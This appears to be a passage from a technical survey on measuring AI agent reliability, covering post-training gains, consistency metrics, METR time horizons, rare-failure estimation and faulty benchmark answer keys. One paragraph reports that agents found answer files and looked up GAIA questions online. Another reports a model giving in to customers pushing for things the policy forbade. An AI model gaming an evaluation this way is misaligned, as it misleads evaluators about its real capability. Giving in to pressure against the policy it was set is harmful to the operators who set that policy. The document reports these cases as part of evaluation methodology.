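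The size of the gain is also uncertain. The average gives equal weight to MATH500, which has 500 problems, and two AIME contests, which have 30 problems each. On MATH500 alone, the gain was 5.5 points. For three of the five models, the reported numbers of unsolved problems don't match the pass@256 scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was built for long reasoning, initially scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256 attempts. A short token limit could cause such low scores, and training that merely led the model to finish its answers would then look like new capability.

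### Whether the same tasks gain each time

An evaluator could learn little from one trained model about the next if training helped different tasks each time. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 trained versions of two small base models. The main analysis covered competition problems that a base model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of its runs.

Duan split the trained versions of each base model into two halves and correlated the halves' average gains across problems. The Spearman–Brown formula, *R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*), uses this correlation, *r*, to estimate the reliability of the average over all versions, *R*. The square root of *R* is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gain that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach. Among versions from independent groups, the ceiling was 0.89 for one base model and 0.90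 for the other. The halves agree partly because every gain subtracts the same noisy estimate of the base model's success rate. When the gains were calculated with separate estimates, the ceilings were 0.80 and 0.84.

These high figures describe averages over several trained versions. A component shared by all versions accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variance in one version's gains, and sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%. Most of the rest was specific to the individual version. Even so, the gains of one existing version predicted those of a new one better than any signal available before training, with a correlation of 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second. The base model's own success rate on a problem predicted gains only weakly, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29, which fits Yang's finding that tasks with equal *p* can end up with very different success rates.

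Which tasks improve with post-training depends mostly on the base model. On problems that both base models could sometimes solve, their average gains correlated at only 0.25. Task difficulties estimated from other models, as in most item response theory (IRT) studies, are therefore unlikely to predict which tasks a given model will improve on.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that whether a model discloses its failures varies much more between training runs than its success on tasks does. Two training runs could therefore produce models with similar accuracy that differ greatly in how often they admit failure, which matters to users who rely on such admissions to catch bad answers.

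### Effects on the failure floor

The RLVR studies described here mostly report pass@k, which gives little information about tasks that a model nearly always solves. The best available evidence on those tasks comes from *KARL*, in which Databricks ran a pool of search questions 16 times each before and after one round of training. Of the questions that the base model solved in only some runs, the trained agent solved 33.3% in every run. Of those that the base model always solved, the trained agent solved 6.4% in only some runs, and there were none that it never solved. Of those that the base model never solved, the trained agent solved 37.2% in some but not all runs.

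The share of questions solved in all 16 runs went up, unless the always-solved questions outnumbered the partly solved ones by more than five to one. This share estimates pass^16, so reliability probably improved. The 6.4% of always-solved questions that were no longer solved every time are weak evidence of damage, because an average failure rate of just 0.4% per run would produce the same figure. Some of the upward movement could also be chance, and a second set of runs by the unchanged base model would show how much.

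Training can make a model worse at skills it had already mastered. In Wang, Li and colleagues' algebra experiments, versions of Llama and Gemma improved overall but got noticeably worse at some individual operations they had previously done well. Qwen models had few such losses. This is probably because training maximizes average reward, so a large gain on many tasks can outweigh a loss on a few.

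Average success can also rise while a task the model sometimes solved becomes one it consistently fails. On Yang's two AIME problems, average success rose from 11% to 41%, even though ProRL failed one of them every time. Losing this problem barely lowers pass^8, because a task with *p* = 0.11 contributed almost nothing to it before training.

Locked tasks can make the failure floor look better. Suppose a base model solves 97 tasks with *p* = 0.9 and three with *p* = 0.1, a failure rate of 12.4% over the tasks it can solve. If training reduces *p* to zero on those three and changes nothing else, the trained model fails 10% of the time on the tasks it can still solve, but its failure rate over the original 100 tasks rises to 12.7%.

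## Whether reliability has improved as fast as accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues compare many models and conclude that reliability hasn't kept up with accuracy. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose steadily while their reliability score improved only a little. But a model that always fails gets full marks on part of that score, which can hide real improvement. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has also grown, at both moderate and higher success rates, but these figures don't show how often a model that completes a task once can do it again.

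### Fifteen models from two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others with known errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. To test the models under changed conditions, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and altered data formats and naming conventions. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

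The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency combines how often the outcome repeats, how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, and how much its costs vary. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

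Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rates, improved clearly in recent models. The ability to predict which tasks would fail improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Tool failures and format changes had little effect on most models' performance, but rewording the instructions still lowered it for several. Outcomes often differed between runs of the same task, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones.

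In November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, still covered the same 15 models. It reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although the new models were noticeably more accurate.

It's hard to say how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the two scores don't share a natural scale. On the dashboard's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But a third of the reliability score is robustness, which has little room to improve because every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it. The lag looks smaller when each score is measured by its distance from perfect. Between the least and the most reliable agent, the failure rate falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, and the shortfall in reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13.

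Predictability, one of the reliability metrics that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of raw accuracy, partly depends on it. If an agent always states 100% confidence, its predictability score equals its accuracy. On the leaderboard, predictability is 0.43 for the least accurate agent and 0.81 for the most accurate. A model can therefore score higher on reliability just by solving more tasks.

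### Full marks for a model that always fails

The outcome-consistency score has the opposite problem, because it can fall when a model solves more tasks. For *N* tasks with success probabilities *pᵢ*, it is

outcome consistency = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (2*pᵢ* − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the model always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the model passes half the time, so a model that fails every task scores 1. For the base model in the shared example, easy tasks contribute 0.64 each, medium tasks 0 and hard tasks 1, so the score is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.46. F scores 0.66 and C scores 0.26.

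The formula equals 2 × agreement − 1, so C's new successes on the hard tasks lower its value, just as they lowered agreement between two runs.

This can distort comparisons over several years. Suppose that every task on a benchmark has the same *p*, and that *p* rises from 0.05 in an early model to 0.5 in a later one and 0.95 in the newest. Outcome consistency falls from 0.81 to 0, then returns to 0.81. Comparing only the first and last models on this measure would suggest no improvement, even though the success rate rose from 5% to 95%.

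The dashboard's figures follow a similar curve. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest among the 15 agents. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55, and the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87.

Small models often look as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. That may be true, but small models could also look consistent because they fail the same tasks every time, a possibility they mention when discussing the hardest GAIA questions.

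A rough correction is possible because outcome consistency can never be lower than (2*A* − 1)², where *A* is the model's accuracy. Reaching that minimum would require the same *p* on every task. The share of the distance between this minimum and 1 that a model covers is

(outcome consistency − (2*A* − 1)²) / (1 − (2*A* − 1)²)

The leaderboard's four most accurate agents have intraclass correlations of 0.71–0.80, and the other eleven have 0.55–0.73. The most accurate agents therefore seem to have gained some consistency beyond what their higher accuracy alone would produce. The evidence is weak, because the leaderboard combines two benchmarks and the intraclass correlation also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

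Using only five runs raises the scores as well. The formula uses the observed success rate in place of the true *p*, so with *K* runs the expected score exceeds the true score by (1 − true score)/*K*. With five runs, the base model would score 0.56 on average, F 0.73 and C 0.41. The expected order of the models stays the same, but scores from studies with different numbers of runs can't be compared.

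The study's preprint had a more serious error. Princeton explains that the original consistency formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so passing four runs out of five scored the same as passing three. After four readers reported the mistake, the researchers switched to the formula above, which gives 0.36 for four passes and 0.04 for three.

### Whether high accuracy makes reliability redundant

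Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement until models are perfectly accurate. A model that passes every task is also perfectly consistent, but they say current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and will still fall short as new, harder benchmarks appear. Until then, they argue, it matters whether a model always fails on the same tasks, because developers can put safeguards around those.

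At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 95%, it can only be between 0.81 and 1, so the measure becomes nearly redundant. But the practical difference remains large. A model that has a 0.95 probability of passing each task on any attempt passes all eight repeats of a task 66% of the time, while one that always passes 95% of the tasks and always fails the rest passes all eight repeats on 95% of tasks. The objection is therefore right about some scores for highly accurate models, but not about the failures that users experience.

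Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model for brainstorming wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest that evaluators weight or leave out metrics depending on how the model will be used.

The study's limited scope is a bigger concern for its conclusion about progress. It covers two benchmarks, and in one of them, τ-bench, a single task makes up almost 4% of the score. Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, so they can't say whether a different scaffold would change the pattern. They also note that testing at temperature zero may overestimate reliability when a model needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

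The Princeton researchers also found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, recognize GAIA from file paths, and look up its questions on websites that host copies. An agent that finds the answers will look both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked these routes in the final version of the study, which is another reason to prefer its figures to the preprint's.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

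METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length as the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

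METR runs each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the task's human time and *p* the predicted success rate, then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α sets the position of the curve, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the two horizons gives

log₂ *t*₅₀ = α/β and log₂ *t*₈₀ = (α − 1.39)/β

so *t*₅₀/*t*₈₀ = 2^(1.39/β). If only α rises, the curve shifts towards longer tasks and both horizons grow by the same factor. A steeper slope brings them closer together. A model that mainly became more dependable on tasks already within its reach should therefore show a smaller ratio between the two horizons.

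METR's estimates for individual models show the opposite. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a series of forum posts, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

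From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80% horizon grew only two and a half times. Taken at face value, this means the length of tasks that models complete about half the time has grown faster than the length of tasks they usually complete.

However, the estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long. A comment in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* says that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than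 on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. A curve that falls as tasks get longer can't match that pattern, and fitting one to it flattens the slope.

A comparison of statistical methods also favors a shift of the whole curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They fitted each method to some groups of related tasks and tested its predictions on others. On 11 of 12 measures, giving every model the same slope predicted better than giving each its own. With a shared slope, the ratio between the horizons is the same for every model by definition. The differences in the table are therefore probably mostly noise, though this doesn't prove that the true slopes are equal. METR likewise describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar.

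Nguyen and Fithian's shared-slope formula is a version of the Rasch formula that uses human time in place of difficulty. They found that human time is a poor substitute for difficulty on tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for models. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall in this range. A small change in success rate there can shift a horizon a lot, so the ratio can change even if all models share the same slope.

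Errors in the human times matter less for this comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error multiplies all task lengths by the same factor, the ratio between the two horizons stays the same.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could strongly affect the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. The data don't establish this, because the fitted logistic curve always approaches 100% on short enough tasks, whereas a model that fails 2% of tasks, however short they are, has no 99% horizon. Estimates made by extending the curves behind the table would also be fragile. They would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of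 about 29 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 9 seconds, although Opus 4.6 has the longer horizon at both 50% and 80%.

### An 80% horizon is not dependable success

The percentage in a time horizon is the average success rate over tasks of the same length, not the success rate on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

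Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the whole data set. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have had the same result every time, but 83% did. An 80% horizon therefore measures the share of tasks that a model can solve more than how dependably it solves each one. Two models with the same horizon, like two with the same accuracy, can differ completely in consistency. METR's six runs per task could be used to distinguish such models.

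A longer horizon also doesn't show whether a model gained capability or reliability. Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of failing each step of a task. It completes 69-step tasks half the time and 22-step tasks 80% of the time. If the failure rate per step drops to 0.5%, both lengths double. The model now completes longer tasks only because it has become more reliable at steps it could already do, as in the algebra experiments on post-training described earlier. New skills could increase both lengths in the same way.

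METR has since updated its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. Longer tasks help measure the upper end of what models can do, but not their rare failures.

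### Success on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, directly tested how success changes as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four ranges by how long a human would take. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. With the standard scaffold, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

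The decline depended strongly on the type of work. With partial credit, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Human time is a poor measure of difficulty for document tasks, because one that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Part of the decline could also come from ending each run after 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens.

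Khanal and colleagues present their work as a study of consistency, and define a "reliability decay curve" as the change in pass^k with task length. But their main results are average single-run success rates and partial-credit scores, not pass^3. These results show that models succeed less often on longer tasks, which could happen even if every model gave the same result on every repeat of a task.

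Their measure of variability has a similar problem. It divides the variance of outcomes on the longer two groups of tasks by the variance on the shorter two. The four strongest models had ratios of 2.37 to 2.60 and the other six had ratios of 1.26 or less, so Khanal and colleagues call a high ratio a sign of capability and advise users to prefer models that have one. Average success alone explains most of this. If *A* is the average success rate, the variance over all runs is *A*(1 − *A*). GLM-4.5 Air's average success fell from 90.7% on the shorter tasks to 72.7% on the longer ones, which gives a ratio of 2.35, close to the reported 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, the calculated and reported ratios are both 1.26. A model that stayed at 91% on long tasks would have a ratio of only 1, so the advice would count against it.

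Khanal and colleagues also claim that, as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. They assume that tasks in the third group have four times as many steps as those in the first, which are the shortest, so a model that passes 75.8% of the first group should pass 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the third. Qwen3 30B, their example, passed only 22.2%. But the same calculation underestimates eight of the ten models. Mistral 24B should have passed 29% and passed 63%. Their averages therefore don't show that success generally falls faster than it would with independent errors.

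The evidence that errors accumulate within single runs is stronger. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) measured accuracy at each step of long tasks and found that it fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Later steps may also be harder, but an early mistake that spoils the rest of a run would produce the same decline.

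Models that perform similarly on short tasks can differ widely on long ones. In Khanal and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B passed 74.7% of the shortest tasks and Qwen3 30B passed 75.8%, but on the longest tasks Llama passed 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%. A scaffold that let the agent keep notes and reread them at every step didn't clearly improve any model's partial credit on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's score from 0.85 to 0.71.

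## Rare failures and wrong answer keys behind near-perfect scores

The best models now pass nearly every task on many easier benchmarks, so making them more reliable means lowering a failure rate that is already small, which hardly changes accuracy. Over a million requests, a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about 1,000 times, while one that succeeds 99.999% of the time fails about 10 times. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with one run each, the first model fails about one task on average and has a 37% chance of passing them all, while the second has a 99% chance. An evaluator needs far more runs than usual and almost perfect answer keys to tell the two apart.

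### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each run with probability *q* and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If an evaluator sees none, the 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The first approximation holds because ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, and the second rounds 2.996 up to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, one clean run of the 40 easy tasks in the shared example rules out only failure rates above about 7%. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the evaluator needs about 474,000 runs in total. For an agent that takes ten minutes per task, 300,000 runs take 5.7 years of running time, although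 many can run in parallel.

Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than putting an upper bound on it. With *n* runs and a true failure rate of *q*, the standard error is about √(*q*/*n*). If *q* is 1 in 100,000 and the evaluator wants a standard error of a tenth of that, *n* has to be 10 million.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

The rule of three assumes that each run is an independent random sample of the work the model will do. Repeated runs of one task satisfy this only if that task is all the evaluator cares about. Suppose a model always fails 1% of the tasks in some field and never fails the others. An evaluator picks 100 tasks at random and runs each 3,000 times. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no failing tasks and all 300,000 runs succeed. Applying the rule with *n* = 300,000 would then put the failure rate below 0.001%, when it is really 1%. The correct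 *n* for a claim about new tasks is 100, which gives an upper bound of 3%.

Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. If each of *N* tasks gets *n* runs, the intraclass correlation (ICC) determines how many runs on different tasks would give an equally precise average:

effective number of runs = *Nn* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC]

The 16 models in the five-run programming study had a median intraclass correlation of 0.74. At that value, five runs on each of 100 tasks give about as much information as single runs on 126 different tasks, and 100 runs on each give only as much as single runs on 135. Repeated runs therefore can't replace a wide range of tasks.

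### Sampling more often where failures are likely

If failures cluster on a few kinds of task, an evaluator can use fewer runs by testing those kinds more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They turned nine problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions, and a formula computed the right answer to each.

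In one version of a math problem template, Jamie can juggle 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, answered that 12 golf balls are blue, but the right answer is 24. About 82% of the model's failures on this template came from versions where the blue fraction was 2/7, although 2/7 is only one of 31 possible fractions.

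The cross-entropy method starts by drawing versions uniformly and recording the failures. It then raises the probability of the names and numbers that were common among the failures, and repeats this for ten rounds. For the final estimate, it mixes the learned probabilities with the uniform ones, so that every version can still come up. It weights each failure by the version's probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling, a correction called importance sampling. For example, if the evaluator draws 2/7 half of the time instead of once in 31, each failure on it counts as 0.065 of a failure. The estimate remains unbiased but varies less, because it uses many more observed failures.

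For equally narrow confidence intervals, most of the savings were more than twofold, and the largest was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. On a problem about popcorn, the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out, so the method saved nothing. Kim and colleagues calculated the savings from the best settings they tried. An evaluator who doesn't know the best settings in advance would probably save less.

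Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong or tied. Voting removes most random lapses and leaves the problems that a model gets wrong repeatedly, which is why the failures cluster. With votes of 4 answers, Gemini failed the fruit problem 0.87% of the time and their method saved almost nothing. With votes of 16, Gemini failed 0.095% of the time and the saving was 156-fold. Users who take a single answer also experience the random lapses, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well for them.

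Even so, the method can distinguish models with nearly identical scores. On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate when answers were decided by a vote among 16 responses. The failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. All three are small, and the strongest current models may fail too rarely for the method to measure at a reasonable cost.

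The upper bounds for the easiest problems are less certain than they look. Where a million samples contained no failures, Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.00053%. This is 5.3/*n* rather than 3/*n* because they use a 99% interval. But to save computing time, they drew the samples repeatedly from stored answers. For Qwen, they stored 16 answers for each of about 100,000 versions, enough for one independent 16-answer vote per version. If only independent votes count, the bound is about 0.005%, ten times higher.

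### What a wrong key does to the score

More runs can't fix a wrong answer key. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and a correct answer to those questions counts as a failure, then

observed failure rate ≈ *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*

If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% appears to fail 2.10% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.001% appears to fail 2.00% of the time. An evaluator could subtract the 2%, but would have to know it precisely. If a check of 500 randomly chosen questions finds 10 wrong keys, the standard error of the estimated share of wrong keys is 0.6 percentage points, six times the larger of the two true failure rates. A perfect score on such a benchmark would suggest memorization, because the model would have to match the wrong keys too.

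Running a model repeatedly on the same question can help distinguish a wrong answer key from an occasional lapse, but not from a consistent weakness in the model, so someone has to read the questions. Fitting an upper asymptote for each question to many models' results, as in the label audit described earlier, can help reviewers choose which questions to read first.

Grading errors can also hide failures. *Veritas* (2026) found 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The reference solutions to these tasks leave the database unchanged, and the grader checks only the database. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of these customer service tests, reports that the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3 on airline tasks although half of its 150 runs ended with an empty response. Its scores dropped substantially once empty responses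 counted as failures.

The rate of grading errors depends on how a benchmark checks results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% were acceptable work or came from broken tasks. On WebArena, which compares answers with a reference, 21.7% of the failures were acceptable work. On WorkArena, where a program inspects the records the agent changed, none of 24 verdicts was wrong.

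### Failures that remain after cleaning

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether the last few errors on easy benchmarks come from the models or the answer keys. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. They call the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks.

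The table shows the number of errors per model, averaged over the 24 models tested, for four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Faulty questions or keys | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
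| Winograd WSC (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions and answer keys caused most of the apparent failures on SVAMP and SQuAD2.0, but nearly all the failures on the pronoun questions were real. Most of the models missed a pronoun question in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting was the best model overall. It made no errors on ten of the fifteen benchmarks but failed 2 of 274 GSM8K questions and 5 of 195 pronoun questions. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts don't describe current models.

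Some of these rare failures turned out to be frequent on a narrow kind of question. Three models had trouble with questions asking which of two events happened second. When the researchers generated more questions in this form, each of the three failed over 85% of them. An older Claude model sometimes rounded up after a division even when the result was a whole number, answering that a school trip needed 738 buses instead of 737. It did this 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

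Cleaned benchmarks are still too small to establish very low failure rates. By the rule of three, o1's perfect score on 273 SVAMP questions only puts its failure rate below about 1.1%. Vendrow and colleagues also did not check questions on which every model agreed with the answer key, so any errors in those answers would remain. Expert checking can also introduce errors. On 100 questions that another team had also checked, the two teams disagreed about one, where an expert on the other team had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

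Answer keys are much less likely to be wrong when a program generates both the question and the answer, as in the templates of Kim and colleagues. But this only works for tasks whose answers a formula can compute, which excludes most customer service and office work.

### Flawed tasks in τ-bench

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. According to *Benchmark*, a page of Princeton's HAL agent leaderboard, these include wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and keys that contradict the airline's policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar error in τ²-bench. A customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 to get $708, but fails because the total in the answer key is $1,628, which includes the canceled flights.

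Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks before they learned of the earlier audit. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues say that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half. That may be somewhat too strong, because they looked for flaws by starting with tasks that nearly every agent failed. This made them more likely to suspect tasks that were merely hard, although they checked each one by hand. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Of the other nine, five appear only in Kirgis and colleagues' list and four only in Cuadron and colleagues' list, so which tasks count as clean depends partly on the auditor.

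Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark can raise an agent's score even if the agent solves no more tasks. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a GPT-4o agent's pass^5, the share of tasks it passed in all five trials, was 20.0% on the full set of airline tasks. It rose to 29.4% without the tasks that had wrong answer keys, and to 32.3% without the tasks that had faulty instructions as well. These percentages correspond to 10 tasks out of 50, 10 out of 34 and 10 out of 31.

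Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the 26 tasks that passed the first audit, and also compared these with the full set. Accuracy and calibration were clearly better on the clean tasks, but consistency and robustness weren't reliably better. Calibration improved because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. The consistency result makes sense too, since an agent that always fails a task because of a wrong key is counted as consistent on it, and removing such tasks can lower its consistency score.

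The maintainers of Yao and colleagues' benchmark added corrected task sets in March 2026, under the name τ³-bench, and marked the original version as outdated. New scores are therefore comparable with older published ones only if both come from the same tasks.

### Repeated sampling of safety prompts

Rare failures matter most when they do harm, as when a model helps with a dangerous request that it normally refuses. Safety benchmarks usually send each prompt once or a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) instead sampled each prompt many times and estimated the failure probability as the share of answers that failed. In a first test with 100 answers per prompt at each temperature, one model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

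Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples substantially underestimates the risk. This is true in the sense that a few samples often fail to reveal that a prompt can fail. A prompt with a 5.5% failure rate produces at least one failure in three answers only 16% of the time, but almost always does in 100 answers. However, the estimate of the average failure rate over many prompts is unbiased even with one answer per prompt. Additional answers mainly show how the failures are spread across prompts.

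In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater counts as a failure every answer that the grading model doesn't label safe and coherent, including gibberish, so the failure rate is higher than the rate of harmful answers. Mistakes by the grading model have the same effect as wrong answer keys. If it mislabels 1% of safe answers as failures, a perfectly safe model appears to fail 1% of the time. Broadwater also notes that answers from one server may not be fully independent, which would make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

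### From the test to actual use

A failure rate from a test applies to actual use only if the mix of tasks is the same. If a share *s_g* of the work consists of tasks of kind *g*, and the model fails those tasks with probability *q_g*, the overall failure rate is Σ *s_g q_g*, which changes with the shares. The rates for each kind of task can carry over, provided that the model, its settings and the software around it stay the same.

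In the juggling problem, versions with 2/7 fail about 25 times as often as the average version, while the other versions fail less than a fifth as often as the average. A user could therefore find the same model much more or much less reliable than the test suggests, depending on which fractions come up. An upper bound from the rule of three has the same limitation, because it covers only the kinds of task the evaluator sampled.

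Safety figures are especially easy to misread in this way. Kim and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI test in which GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time, which they translate to over 500 failures per million queries. That estimate holds only if every query resembles the test prompts. If only one query in a thousand resembled them and the rest never led to a violation, there would be about 0.6 failures per million.

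A verified failure shows that the model can fail in that way, whatever the mix of tasks. One model is more reliable than another for every mix only if it fails less often on every kind of task. gpt-oss-20b failed less often than Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the fish problem, but on a problem about placing objects on trays it failed 0.16% of the time and Qwen had no recorded failures, so neither model is more reliable in general.

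A model's reliability also depends on how customers behave. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 valid airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the cleaned benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline whose customers often argue would see a large difference between the two models despite their similar scores.

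## Designing a before-and-after comparison

A training step can improve worst-case reliability, peak capability, both or neither. To find out which, an evaluator can run the old and new versions of the model many times on the same tasks. The result depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator picks, how they divide the runs among those tasks, and whether they compare the versions task by task.

### A protocol

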